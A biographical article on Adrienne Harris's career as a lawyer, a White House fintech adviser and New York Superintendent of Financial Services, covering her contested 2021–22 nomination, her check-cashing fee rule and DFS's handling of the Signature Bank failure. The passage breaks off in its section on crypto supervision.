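# Adrienne Harris: from White House economic policy to New York Superintendent of Financial Services

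## What training and federal work prepared Harris to regulate finance?

Adrienne A. Harris is an American lawyer and financial regulator. She led the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) as Superintendent from September 2021 to October 2025. Before that, she practised law at a Wall Street firm, worked at the US Treasury and the White House under President Barack Obama, and spent more than four years in business and academia.

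Governor Andrew Cuomo and the state legislature created the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) through the 2011 budget by merging the state's Banking and Insurance Departments, and it opened on 3 October 2011. The banking side dates to 1829, when New York set up the first autonomous bank supervisor in the United States. The merger's stated purpose was to modernise regulation and have one agency oversee a wider range of financial products. DFS oversees state-chartered banks and trust companies, credit unions, insurers and their agents, mortgage lenders, money transmitters and check cashers. Since 2015 it has also overseen virtual currency firms, which need either a licence known as the BitLicense or a limited purpose trust charter. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the law firm where Harris began her career and to which she has since returned, puts the total at nearly 3,000 institutions.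 DFS writes rules for these firms, periodically examines their books, controls and management, and brings enforcement actions when it finds violations.

The governor nominates and the state Senate confirms the superintendent, though an acting superintendent can run the department without confirmation. Governor Kathy Hochul, Cuomo's successor, nominated Harris in August 2021, and CoinDesk's *Adrienne A. Harris*, a conference biography, dates her arrival to September. She was already acting superintendent when ThinkAdvisor (2021) reported the nomination late that month. The Senate confirmed her on 25 January 2022, according to the Milken Institute's *Adrienne Harris*.

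A state office like this matters well beyond the state because American finance has no single regulator. States and the federal government both charter banks, and states do most insurance regulation. New York is also the country's financial capital. In NCRC's *A Conversation At The 2025 Just Economy Conference* (2025), the transcript of a talk to a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, Harris described having to write one overdraft rule for firms ranging from very small community banks to global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The department has also fined foreign banks over their money-laundering controls, including Standard Chartered, of London, $300 million in 2014 and Deutsche Bank, of Frankfurt, $425 million in January 2017.

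Harris's fellow state bank regulators elected her to represent them on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a federal body of senior regulators that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. She was the first New York superintendent to hold that role.

### Law school and the law firm

Harris graduated from Georgetown University in 2003, with honours and as a John Carroll Scholar. She then earned a law degree at Columbia, where she was a member of the Columbia Law Review, and an MBA at New York University's Stern School of Business, specialising in economics and management. Georgetown University's *Adrienne A. Harris (C’03)* gives a date only for her Georgetown degree.

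Her interest in finance as a public question seems to predate all this. At a 2016 Brookings Institution panel in Washington, *How to Make Fintech Work for All Americans*, she recalled that her law school application had been about what the social contract meant for government and what it might mean for a business. She called financial services an interesting place to think about both.

As an associate, or junior lawyer, at Sullivan & Cromwell, Harris worked for American and foreign clients on litigation, enforcement and regulatory matters. According to Georgetown's profile, she also worked on mergers and acquisitions, and her clients in regulatory proceedings were financial institutions. So she first dealt with financial regulators as counsel for the firms they oversaw. During the same years she advised local, state and national political campaigns and transitions. Aaron Klein of Brookings,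 who introduced her at the 2016 panel, mentioned work for governors in New York and politicians in New Jersey, whom he did not name. He also said she had clerked for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court whose district includes Wall Street. Clerks there research the law and help judges draft opinions.

### Treasury and the National Economic Council

Harris joined the Treasury in 2013 as a senior adviser. She advised Mary Miller, who was under secretary for domestic finance and acting deputy secretary, and then Sarah Bloom Raskin, the deputy secretary. (ThinkAdvisor made her an adviser to the treasury secretary, which is one rung too high.) Sullivan & Cromwell lists four areas of work:

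- financial reform after the 2008 crisis;
- possible remedies for the burden of student loans;
- the connection between foreign investment and national security, a Treasury concern because the department chairs the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies;
- financial inclusion, meaning access to affordable accounts, payments and credit for people whom banks serve badly.

This list shows the subjects Harris worked on but not the results, and an adviser's share in a department's decisions is hard to trace.

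In 2015 Harris moved to the White House as Special Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. She managed the financial services portfolio at the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy across departments. Much of her work concerned the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act tightened supervision of the largest banks, brought most derivatives trading under regulation, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Federal agencies were still writing rules under the act when Harris arrived. Her portfolio also covered consumer protection, cybersecurity and housing finance reform, which was largely about what to do with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008.

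The job carried influence but little direct power. The council does not license or examine banks, and the main financial regulators are independent of the White House. Anjan Mukherjee, then counselor to the treasury secretary, told the Brookings audience that in such a fragmented system the Treasury's role was to convene and facilitate. Harris agreed and said that a white paper, like a meeting, is a way of convening, because few bodies outside government can gather a whole industry's views, digest them and report back with authority. Her federal years gave her practice in that sort of coordination, but not in running examinations or imposing penalties, which make up much of a superintendent's work.

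### Fintech at the White House

Harris's best documented White House work is her part in federal policy on fintech, or financial technology, which covers financial services built on new technology and the companies that sell them. The Brookings Institution (2015) listed her as the National Economic Council's participant in a blockchain roundtable planned for January 2016, alongside Lael Brainard of the Federal Reserve's board, officials from other regulators, and people from digital currency companies.

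On 10 June 2016 the White House held a half-day FinTech Summit. CoinDesk's *White House Fuels Growing Blockchain Interest on Capitol Hill* (2016) reported that one participant estimated the audience at about 100, including people from JP Morgan, PayPal and Microsoft. Comments were off the record, but *The Future of Finance is Now* (2016), a White House post that CoinDesk attributed to Harris, outlines the agenda. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker led a panel on government's role in innovation, and other sessions covered small business credit, big data and civil rights, consumers' financial health, and development abroad. Harris gave the closing remarks. Skinner (2016), a fintech commentator who attended and called Harris a good friend, credited her with organising the whole day. Four months later, Klein also introduced her as the White House's leader on fintech and said she had helped to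 host the event.

The October panel is the fullest record of Harris's views at the time. She argued that it is very expensive to be poor, and often told audiences how much a woman called Jane spent in the first fifteen days of a month just to get access to her own money. Harris blamed an ageing financial architecture and financial services that do not meet their customers' needs. She thought policy makers underrated what poor people already know, though she did not object to financial education. Someone living paycheck to paycheck often knows which day a check will clear, and that Wal-Mart charges $3 to cash it while the corner shop charges $5.

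She worried more that technology had made spending easier without changing how people learn about money. She imagined a phone prompting its owner at the grocery store to spend $150 instead of the usual $200, put $30 into a college savings account and $20 towards the credit card. When Klein asked the panel for the greatest promise of fintech, Harris agreed with Jonathan Miller of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that it was faster payments. She said that people whose income exceeds their expenses still end up with costly lenders because the money arrives a few days late, and that better infrastructure would solve this without any "flashy new product".

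The panel's title encouraged optimism, and Harris said noticeably less about risk than Mukherjee, who pointed out that lending algorithms could produce unfair results and that many of the new credit models had never been through a downturn.

Most later accounts of this period mention two bodies, the Interagency Fintech Working Group and the Distributed Ledger Technology Task Force. Distributed ledgers, which include blockchains, are shared databases that many computers keep in step without a central record keeper. ThinkAdvisor in 2021 and the Financial Health Network's *Adrienne A. Harris*, a profile that predates her time at DFS, both describe Harris as having chaired the two groups. Georgetown's profile and *Adrienne Harris*, from the company directors' association NACD, both date from after she left DFS and credit her with "establishing and chairing" them. The wording is close enough to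 suggest a common text, probably from Harris herself.

Klein's 2016 introduction mentions neither group, and Harris did not bring them up on the panel. The only interagency working group discussed there was one the Treasury had set up for marketplace lending, in which online platforms match borrowers with investors. Harris held the fintech portfolio, so she quite plausibly chaired the White House's fintech groups, but only the later biographies say she founded them.

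### The framework of January 2017

The National Economic Council published its white paper, *A Framework for FinTech*, on 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump took office. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's client note, *Obama Administration Issues a Fintech Policy Whitepaper*, traces the paper to the June summit. The council argued that the United States still led the world in fintech by total investment, but that the government needed to keep developing a strategy.

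The paper ran to eleven pages and had two parts. The first set six objectives for government policy: to encourage useful innovation, widen fair access to capital, improve financial inclusion and health at home and abroad, deal with risks to financial stability, modernise the regulatory system, and keep the country competitive. The second part offered ten principles, which Brave New Coin's *The White House, Donald Trump, Wall Street and FinTech*, a column by Skinner, lists in full. In substance they are:

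1. Consider the financial ecosystem as a whole.
2. Begin with the consumer.
3. Promote financial inclusion and financial health, safely.
4. Recognise that technology can be biased, and correct for it.
5. Be as transparent as possible.
6. Make systems work together, and harmonise technical standards.
7. Design in cybersecurity, data security and privacy from the outset.
8. Make financial infrastructure more efficient and effective.
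9. Protect financial stability.
10. Keep up and strengthen engagement across sectors.

Some of these had come up at Brookings three months earlier. The fourth matches Mukherjee's warning that an algorithm can pick up unintended correlations and produce a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group under a rule that looks neutral. The seventh matches his remark that the internet's designers built it for connectivity and left security out.

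The principles were not binding. Skinner, who had supported the work, noted that the paper contained no call to action or next steps, and attributed this to the change of administration. A contributor to Bank Director's *Departing Administration Leaves Gift of Fintech Principles*, who had joined some of the conversations behind the paper, viewed the timing more favorably, as a pragmatic attempt to leave the next administration ideas to build on. Both were close to the project, and neither named a regulator that had agreed to change anything because of it.

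Harris's role in the framework is better documented than her founding of the two groups. Skinner, writing within days of publication, described the framework as the work of Harris and her team, and it came from the council whose financial services portfolio she managed. At Brookings she had urged regulators, policy makers and companies to "start with the consumer in mind", and the framework's second principle uses the same words. The phrase is common, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Skinner's account. This evidence suggests that she led the work, though who drafted which passages is unknown.

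She left the White House that same month. She later became general counsel and chief business officer of States Title, a title insurance company (Insurance Journal, 2021).

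## Why did her work for fintech companies make her nomination contested?

Between January 2017 and September 2021, Harris helped run an insurance startup, taught at the University of Michigan, and took on about twenty board seats and advisory roles, many with fintech companies. DFS had already subpoenaed one of those companies. When Governor Hochul chose her as superintendent, progressive groups and some legislators argued that she was too close to the industry. Her supporters thought the same experience qualified her for the job.

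### States Title

Title insurance protects home buyers and mortgage lenders against losses from a defect in the legal title to a property, such as an old debt secured on the house or an unknown heir with a claim to it. Most insurance covers future events, but a title defect usually exists, unnoticed, when the policy begins, so insurers put much of their effort into searching old records before the sale. According to 8th Light's *Using AI to Shift the Title Insurance Industry*, a software company's account of its own work in the field, the search usually takes one to two weeks because county records vary in layout and often contain handwritten corrections.

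States Title, a San Francisco startup, used machine learning to predict how likely a property was to have a title defect and how serious it would be, hoping to issue policies faster and more cheaply. California licensed the company in August 2018, making it the first insurtech title insurer based in the state, according to *California Approves State’s ‘First Insurtech’ Title Insurer* (2018), a notice from ALTA, the industry's trade association. In 2019 the company bought North American Title Insurance Company, which could operate in 39 states. Until then, States Title had licences only in California and Arizona, according to ALTA's *States Title Adds to Board of Directors* (2019).

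Harris was the founding general counsel and chief business officer of States Title. Her biographies say little about the work. Insurers need permission from each state where they sell, so a general counsel would normally deal with state insurance regulators, and she probably learned there how a young company experiences state supervision. She had left her executive posts by autumn 2019, when *Welcoming new faculty*, a notice from the Ford School, Michigan's public policy school, introduced her as a former States Title executive. She stayed on as an adviser and still held that role when Hochul nominated her. By then the company had renamed itself Doma and gone public by merging with a listed shell company on 28 July 2021. Doma's *Prospectus* promised simpler home purchases through "machine intelligence" and warned investors of a history of net losses.

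### Research and teaching at Michigan

Harris was working with the University of Michigan before she joined its faculty. In December 2018, she and Michael Barr, the Ford School's dean, wrote the opening brief for a project on how central banks could widen access to finance. The Gates Foundation funded the work with a $950,000 grant to the university's Center on Finance, Law and Policy. The brief was later published as Harris and Barr (2019) in *Central Bank of the Future*. In 2019, Harris became a professor of practice, a post for people with careers outside academia. By August 2021, she was also the Center's faculty co-director.

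She taught two new courses, FinTech Policy and FinTech Entrepreneurship, and was teaching the second when Hochul nominated her. Her main research came out of the Gates project. In July 2020 she, Barr, Lev Menand and Michael Xu published a paper on how central banks could design payment systems that serve poorer households better. An article that followed in October, which Ford School's *Barr and Harris call for more inclusive payments systems* (2020) summarises, asked central banks to:

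- expand low-fee and no-fee accounts;
- settle retail payments in real time, so that people can use their money at once;
- eliminate predatory practices and prohibit excessive fees;
- cut the number of intermediaries in cross-border payments.

Real-time settlement was the improvement Harris most wanted from fintech in 2016. The Central Bank of the Future project ended in July 2021, after eight working papers, two conferences and a data set on central banks' duties towards financial inclusion. The Center on Finance, Law and Policy's *Central Bank of the Future project concludes with insights on technology* (2021) credits Harris and Barr with leading the project. Three student research assistants co-wrote its final paper, which summarised the project's main themes, including the use of AI and distributed ledgers, and made nine recommendations for further research.

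Harris also worked on Joe Biden's presidential transition from August 2020 to January 2021. She was on the team reviewing the Federal Reserve and the banking and securities regulators (Ford School, 2020).

### Boards and advisory roles

The opposition to Harris centred on her part-time work. Schwartz (2023), in *Why the biggest players in crypto are worried about Adrienne Harris*, a Fortune profile, drew on her 2021 financial disclosure forms, which listed board seats at ten companies and nonprofits and advisory roles at eleven others. New York Focus, a nonprofit news site that covered the nomination closely, counted well over a dozen past and present positions at fintech or related firms. The main ones were:

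| Organisation | What it does | Harris's role |
|---|---|---|
| Brunswick Group | Advises companies on regulation, mergers and communications | Senior adviser, Washington office |
| Financial Health Network | Nonprofit that promotes consumers' financial health | Director |
| Beneficial State Bank | Californian community development lender | Director |
| Homie | Property startup in Utah | Director |
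| NYCA Partners | Venture capital firm that invested in Brigit | Adviser from 2020 |
| Digital Dollar Project | Promotes work on a digital US dollar | Director |
| Brigit | App that advances small sums before payday | Adviser, 2020–2021 |
| LendingClub | Online lender and owner of a bank | Director from 29 July 2021 |

The evidence for the Digital Dollar seat is weaker than for the rest. It comes from a CoinDesk story of 31 August 2021, which CryptoNewz (2021) carried. Harris was also an early-stage investor in fintech companies, according to Brunswick Group, and her personal website offered firms paid advice on how to "future-proof" their operations.

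One of these organisations, Beneficial State Bank, was a community development financial institution, which meant its purpose was to lend where ordinary banks lend too little. The groups that opposed Harris wanted DFS to support more such institutions. But she had also served on the board of the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, which New York Focus described as lobbying to remove regulatory obstacles for fintech companies.

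### From nomination to acting superintendent

The vacancy arose from Andrew Cuomo's resignation as governor in August 2021, after the state attorney general reported on sexual harassment allegations against him. Hochul promised to replace the staff implicated in the report. Linda Lacewell, the superintendent since 2019, was close to Cuomo and had become caught up in the scandal. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that her last day was 24 August, and according to Business Insurance, Shirin Emami briefly ran the department.

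Hochul nominated Harris on 31 August, a week after Lacewell left. Hochul said her administration would protect consumers and work for an equitable economic recovery, and cited Harris's White House work and "vast experience in the private sector". Harris took over as acting superintendent in September. The Senate did not vote until January, so her opponents had four months to organise, and she could answer them while in office.

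Her opponents began their campaign within a week. The American Prospect's *A Fintech Fox In The Regulatory Henhouse* (2021), by Timi Iwayemi and Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against conflicts of interest in government, attacked her views as well as her employers. By mid-September four Democratic senators had said they would vote against her: Alessandra Biaggi, Jabari Brisport, Julia Salazar and Michael Gianaris, the deputy majority leader. In November a coalition asked Hochul to withdraw the nomination, and New Economy Project's *Statement from 25 New York Groups* (2021) called for someone "without conflicts of interest" who would put enforcement and supervision first.

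The nomination also raised questions about Hochul. She had worked for M&T Bank, and critics were already questioning the business ties of her senior appointees. Assemblyman Ron Kim said Hochul was going "back to the Cuomo playbook" by courting the finance industry for campaign money. Neil Breslin, who chaired the Senate's insurance committee, saw the nomination as a break with Cuomo. He told City & State (*Backlash grows over Hochul DFS nominee*, 2021) that Harris had better credentials than her two predecessors, and he liked that she was neither a prosecutor nor someone who had worked for Cuomo.

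### An "affirmative mindset"

Much of the argument focused on an interview Harris gave to Michigan's business school in 2020. She said American regulators tend to let the market go ahead subject to a "list of no-no's", and add to the list whenever somebody finds a new abuse. She preferred to start from an outcome, such as financial inclusion or consumer protection. She said regulators looked for the hidden fee in fintech "instead of approaching it, again, with this affirmative mindset".

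Iwayemi and Moran accepted that a regulator should know what its rules are for, but replied that firms obey only when the law spells out what they may not do, and that looking for hidden fees is a regulator's job. The New Economy Project, which helped to organise the coalition, called her approach "light-touch". That is a fair reading of the interview, but it fits her other work that year less well. The payments article of October 2020 recommended that authorities prohibit excessive fees.

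Harris publicly answered her opponents before the Senate Finance Committee on 24 January 2022. She said fintech services "should all be strongly regulated", "just like incumbent financial services", a clear commitment against the special exemptions they had feared. She also presented her background as an advantage, saying, "I understand the tricks that companies play to skirt regulation." Senator John Liu, a Democrat from Queens, was not satisfied and said she had not taken the chance he gave her to explain her earlier remarks about regulation and innovation.

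### Brigit and the meaning of a loan

To treat new and existing products equally, a regulator must first decide which existing product a new one resembles, and this was hard to do with Brigit. The app advanced up to $250 to people short of money before payday and charged $9.99 a month for membership. New York caps interest on payday loans at 25% a year, which in effect bans them. If the membership fee counted as interest on a single $250 advance repaid after a month, the annual rate would be about 48%. The cap would not apply if the advance was not a loan or the fee was not interest.

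In August 2019 DFS announced that it was leading a multistate investigation of payroll advance companies. *NYDFS announces multistate investigation of payroll advance industry* (2019), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the department's suspicions, including that some firms disguised unlawful interest as "tips" and membership fees. New York Focus reported that DFS subpoenaed Brigit that year over its effective rates, though a subpoena does not establish wrongdoing. Harris became an adviser to Brigit after the subpoena. While in that role, she told the business school interviewer that she was not sure she understood why apps like Brigit and its competitor Earnin were controversial. She said they gave people access to wages they had already earned, as an alternative to payday loans.

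*Toward a more fair and inclusive financial system* (2020), an article about Harris's new courses from her own university's Center on Finance, Law and Policy, warned that some loan apps charge enormous interest rates and disguise their fees. Moran expected that as superintendent Harris would resist treating such products as payday loans. Her promise of equal regulation did not address this concern, because she could keep it whether or not she classified them as payday loans.

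The dispute continued after her nomination. Brigit agreed to pay $18 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived customers about "instant" advances and made membership hard to cancel. Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Brigit Fails to Escape NY Earned-Wage Access Fee Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York held in 2026 that Brigit's advances were debt and let a lawsuit under federal lending laws proceed. These cases were not about Harris's advice, but they support her critics' view that the product raised a real legal question.

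### LendingClub

Harris's link to LendingClub was easier to criticize. On 14 July 2021 the company announced that it had settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which had sued it in 2018. The FTC alleged that LendingClub promised loans with "no hidden fees" but deducted hundreds or even thousands of dollars, told people it had approved their loans when it had not, and took money from bank accounts without permission. LendingClub agreed to pay $18 million, the same sum that Brigit later paid, but said it had never agreed with the allegations. The next day LendingClub (2021) announced Harris's appointment to its board, effective 29 July, with seats on the committees for pay, governance and operational risk.

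The FTC's lawsuit was more than three years old by then, so the settlement doesn't reflect anything Harris did. Critics could still reasonably question her judgement in joining, especially as her statement that day praised the company's "fairness, simplicity and heart". She could have defended the move as a chance to improve a company that had just become a bank, but accounts of the hearing don't mention that argument, and she responded by resigning.

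### Resignations and recusal

In September 2021, New York Focus repeatedly asked Hochul and Harris whether Harris would leave her fintech boards, how much she had earned from them, and what would prevent conflicts of interest. Neither replied. At the hearing, Harris said she had stepped down from every fintech company she had worked with in recent years, and promised a strict conflict-of-interest policy under which she would recuse herself from any decision about those companies.

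Her assurances dealt with the most direct conflict, a superintendent ruling on a firm that was paying her. Liu called them "a pretty standard line" for people who move between government and business. But recusal from decisions about named companies does not cover a superintendent's rules and guidance, which can affect a whole industry, including her former clients. City & State had noted in September that it was unclear whether she held stakes in industries she would oversee, and her published assurances concerned her jobs and decisions rather than her shares.

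### The first months and the vote

Harris's record as acting superintendent helped her more than her assurances did with at least one opponent. In those months DFS moved to bring climate risk into insurance regulation, studied access to credit for businesses owned by women and minorities, and secured $3.1 million in restitution from health insurers that had improperly denied mental health and addiction treatment. Charles Khan of the Strong Economy for All Coalition, one of the groups against her, said the restitution "is what we want DFS to be doing", but he still objected to her long friendliness with industry. None of these measures concerned fintech, so although they showed that she would act against insurers, they left open how she would treat fintech companies.

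*Former Obama Advisor and Finance Executive Confirmed* (Mellins, 2022), a New York Focus report, describes an intense effort to win over legislators. Harris told the committee that she had met nearly every Democratic senator and several Republicans. Senator James Sanders, who had found some of her past statements troubling, went through them with her line by line and was convinced. She also had powerful allies: Hochul's administration, the lobbyist Patrick Jenkins, and Kathryn Wylde, who ran the Partnership for New York City, a business group, and dismissed the opposition as a "knee-jerk reaction" to anyone from the private sector. Khan thought few legislators would risk upsetting all of them. Some of the early praise came from people with ties to Harris, such as Daniel Gorfine, who called her "an excellent choice" and had co-founded the Digital Dollar Project.

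No one on the Finance Committee voted against her. Three of its 23 members, Liu, Salazar and Gustavo Rivera, voted "no recommendation". The full Senate confirmed her the next day, 25 January 2022, with nine of 63 senators voting no:

- five Democrats: Biaggi, Brisport, Gianaris, Liu and Jessica Ramos;
- four Republicans: Phil Boyle, Peter Oberacker, Dan Stec and James Tedisco.

Rivera voted yes, saying that Harris's qualifications and her view of the department's role met the standard. Salazar had promised in September to oppose her but was not among the nine who voted no. Boyle had called her résumé impressive that same month but voted against her. The Democrats' objections were public and mostly about fintech, while the Republicans' reasons are less clear. Harris took the oath that day.

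## How did she run the department through a bank failure and a crypto collapse?

Harris took over DFS wanting to prove that a regulator can both help business and protect consumers. In another conversation with Aaron Klein, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How New York Is Regulating Financial Services* (2025), she said people often assume that a regulator must choose between the two aims. She argued that they reinforce each other, although pursuing both is harder than pursuing one.

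She collected data first, consulted everyone with a stake in the product, and then adapted an existing rule to fit it. When advocates asked her to require certain marketing disclosures for one product, she had staff read the companies' websites, and they found that most companies already made the disclosures. She thought a rule might still be worthwhile, but wanted to start from the facts. This approach is harder to apply when a rule moves money from companies to their customers, as one of her first did.

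### Check-cashing fees

A check casher pays out a check immediately and keeps a percentage, while a bank may hold the money for days. The superintendent sets the maximum percentage. From 2005 New York raised it automatically every year in line with consumer prices, the only state to do so, according to the Bronx Times' *State Financial Services adopts updated check-cashing regulation, caps maximum allowable fee*. If wages rose with prices, check cashers took a higher percentage of a bigger check.

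Early in 2022 Harris's staff gave her the next increase to sign. She refused, because she couldn't see why general inflation should measure the cost of cashing a check. In February she issued an emergency regulation that kept the maximum at 2.27%. Orrick (2022) noted that DFS also promised a new method for setting the fee. The final rule of January 2023 ended the automatic increases and set two limits:

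- 1.5% for government benefit checks and tax refunds;
- 2.2% or $1, whichever is greater, for other checks made out to individuals.

The maximum fee for cashing a $1,000 benefit check therefore fell from $22.70 to $15, but the maximum fee for a $1,000 paycheck fell by only 70 cents. From January 2027, and every five years after that, check cashers may ask for an increase if they submit five years of cost and profit figures.

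In Consumer Reports' *Coalition Letter of Support for New York State Department of Financial Services*, community and legal services groups supported the change. The industry sued in March 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Check Cashers Sue to Stop New State Rules Capping Fees* (2023) reported the industry's prediction that "countless" check cashers would close. At Brookings, Harris replied to such warnings that "just because you're essential doesn't mean you get to be predatory".

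Harris won in December 2023, when Justice John Kelley of the New York County Supreme Court, a trial court, held in *Baychester Payment Ctr. v New York State Dept. of Fin. Servs* (2023) that the rule had a rational basis. Courts give agencies wide latitude in setting rates, and he found that no law guaranteed check cashers a particular level of profit. He did not have to decide whether shops would close. Mass closures from the 2.2% limit look unlikely, because DFS found that check cashers were already charging less than that in 2021, 2.17% on average. The lower rate for benefit checks and the loss of annual increases probably cost them more than the limit did.

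Harris (2025) said in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that customers saved more than $22 million over 2022 and 2023. The new limits did not exist in 2022, so that year's savings must have come from the freeze. The total is therefore a DFS estimate that depends on how much fees would otherwise have risen.

Harris also told Klein that DFS had made a concession to check cashers. An old rule required each shop to have a minimum floor area so that visiting examiners had somewhere to sit. Examiners can now do much of their work remotely, and rent is a New York check casher's largest cost, so DFS reduced the minimum. This fits her theory better than the fee limits do, because it lowered the companies' costs without taking anything from customers.

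Under Harris, DFS proposed overdraft rules in January 2025 that would allow no more than three fees a day and no fee larger than the transaction. The state also gave DFS authority over buy now, pay later loans, which split a purchase into instalments, and by October her staff were drafting rules on the loans' fees, disclosures and credit reporting.

### Rebuilding the department

Harris was the first superintendent who had not been a prosecutor, and she thought DFS had relied too much on enforcement. Ideally, she said, examiners find a problem early and the company fixes it. But DFS had not hired a new class of examiners since 2018. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*, Harris (2024) described the department she had joined as a "lone wolf prosecutor" with low morale, high turnover, decades-old technology and backlogs in every division. She was asking legislators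 for money, so she had a reason to stress how bad things had been.

Harris first worked out what could go wrong in the financial system if particular jobs stayed empty. She took this analysis to legislators, companies and consumer advocates. The companies DFS regulates fund it through charges, but the state budget limits what it can spend. She said the budget for the 2023 fiscal year was the first to fund it fully.

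Between January 2022 and February 2025, DFS hired 548 people, including 179 examiner trainees, and made 481 promotions. In PYMNTS's *Adrienne Harris Reflects on Four Years of Redefining Financial Regulation* (2025), an interview from her last days in office, she counted more than 1,200 hires and promotions. That total includes promotions and leaves out departures, so it doesn't measure the department's growth. Federal regulators paid 30 to 50 percent more for similar jobs and kept hiring away her staff. Even in 2025, DFS's staffing target was well below the one set at its creation, although the state had since given it crypto companies, student loan servicers and other industries to oversee.

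About $60 million over five years went to technology. Harris had found the department using five payment systems and Lotus Notes, an office program so old that some of her staff had never heard of it. The replacement, DFS Connect, is a single portal for licensing, examinations and correspondence. Its first two functions went live in 2024, and in March 2025 she said the whole project would take three years instead of five.

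To reduce the backlog, Harris had each division list every filing more than 60 days old and meet with her monthly to explain any that had not moved. The list had to get shorter each month. By its own count, DFS cleared more than 11,000 old filings in 2023 and more than 30,000 by early 2025, though some remained.

### The failure of Signature Bank

Signature Bank, one of the largest banks DFS supervised, failed while the department was still training its new examiners. The bank lent mainly to mid-sized businesses and against commercial property. Its deposits grew from $40 billion at the end of 2019 to $106 billion at the end of 2021. By then 92 percent of the money was uninsured, mostly because it was in accounts above the federal insurance limit of $250,000. Uninsured depositors have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, so the bank needed plenty of cash, or assets it could quickly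 borrow against.

DFS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly examined Signature and rated it from 1 (best) to 5, overall and in areas such as management and liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. In 2019 they lowered the liquidity rating from 2 to 3, "less than satisfactory", and made 18 recommendations. They repeated their concerns in the next two examinations, and many of the problems remained when the bank failed. Its overall rating nevertheless stayed at 2, or satisfactory, until the day before it closed.

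*Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (Harris, 2023), her testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, describes Signature Bank's last three days. Silvergate, a Californian bank with many crypto clients, had announced on 8 March 2023 that it would wind down, and Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March. That day Signature's customers withdrew $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, within hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $5.6 billion, but Signature had never arranged to pledge assets there, so another lender, the Federal Home Loan Bank, had to give up its first claim on collateral it already held. The Federal Reserve also kept its payment system open four and a half hours late, until 11:30 p.m. Signature sent out about $14 billion and avoided default, though roughly 1,000 payments were still waiting.

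On Saturday the regulators asked for figures by 4 p.m. to judge whether the bank could open on Monday. Incomplete data began to arrive at 4:44. Executives had insisted that they had more than $5 billion in securities available to pledge, but at 10 p.m. they cut this to $900 million without explanation. In later interviews, including American Banker's *New York's Top Financial Regulator on the Lessons of the Banking Crisis* (2023), Harris said an estimate of collateral had fallen from $6 billion to $500 million within 12 hours. She may have been rounding the same figures or describing a different estimate. Her Senate statement is more precise, but either way, the bank did not know how much it could borrow.

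Signature also expected $5 billion from a crypto company that DFS supervised. The company told DFS that the amount was about half that and would not arrive before Tuesday. On Sunday the bank produced four different liquidity plans in just over three hours. The regulators could count on $4.27 billion for Monday morning, against at least $7.4 billion in known withdrawals and any new ones. DFS had looked for a buyer, but none would take the bank unless the federal government shared the losses. At about 5:30 p.m., DFS took possession of Signature and handed it to the FDIC.

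Federal authorities then protected all depositors, including the uninsured. The FDIC put the cost to its insurance fund at about $2.4 billion, according to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York*.

### The dispute over the closure

Signature's directors included Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Harris had worked on at the White House. Frank argued that the bank could have survived and accused regulators of closing it to send a message about crypto. Schwartz reported that many crypto executives also saw the closure as an attack on their industry.

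Harris denied it. She told the Senate that crypto companies held about 20 percent of Signature's deposits and accounted for roughly the same share of the withdrawals. Her figures suggest that crypto clients did not lead the run, but they can't show why DFS closed the bank. The shortfall is better evidence of that. Signature could not cover at least $3 billion of known withdrawals, which gave DFS a strong reason to close it whatever business its customers were in. For Frank to be right, the Federal Reserve would have had to accept collateral it had already refused or said would take weeks to assess, or new deposits would have had to arrive in time.

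These figures come from DFS, which was defending its own decision. The FDIC reached a similar view of the cause. The House Financial Services Committee's *FDIC Signature Bank Report Summary* (2023) attributes the failure to a run on a bank short of cash, with poor management as the root cause. But the FDIC had also supervised Signature, and it counted its own failings among the causes. Harris acknowledged that even a better prepared bank might not have survived another day of panic.

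She was fairly candid about DFS's supervision. She told the Senate of a "long-running failure to maintain adequate staffing levels" and said regulatory processes had not kept up with the speed of modern finance. An examination of a bank's 2020 business might take place in 2021 and lead to corrections in 2022. When she had the process mapped, she found three people doing the same job. More seriously, examiners could keep giving a bank a rating of 3 every year without the department's leaders having to act. Much of this began before her time, though the 2021 findings were due to be addressed while she was in charge.

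DFS reviewed several years of ratings to find other banks with repeated 3s. Harris told Klein that if "you had a kid who was getting Cs in math" every semester, you would step in. Examiners must now report repeated 3s to senior management, who decide whether the bank needs an extra examination, a written agreement or a formal order.

DFS also piloted what it calls operational stress testing. An ordinary stress test measures whether a bank has enough money to survive a shock. In the pilot, a few banks had to act as if they were in a crisis weekend and produce the kind of data that Signature could not. Harris said DFS had carried out all the recommendations in its report on Signature's failure, but the pilot was small, and no comparable bank run has yet tested the new procedures.

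The crisis also gave her an argument to make in Washington, where she had joined the Financial Stability Oversight Council in December 2022, three months before the failure. She argued afterwards that liquidity rules date from before customers could empty an account by phone between two subway stops.

### Crypto licensing and guidance

Harris thought DFS should supervise crypto products much as it does banks, because they existed and could do harm. She did not think a regulator should decide whether crypto is worthwhile. New York already had the BitLicense and the trust charter, but only a handful of staff to apply the rules. She expanded the crypto unit to more than 60 people, including examiners, forensic accountants and specialists from the industry. Licensed companies underwent regular examinations and had to follow the same cybersecurity and money-laundering rules as banks.

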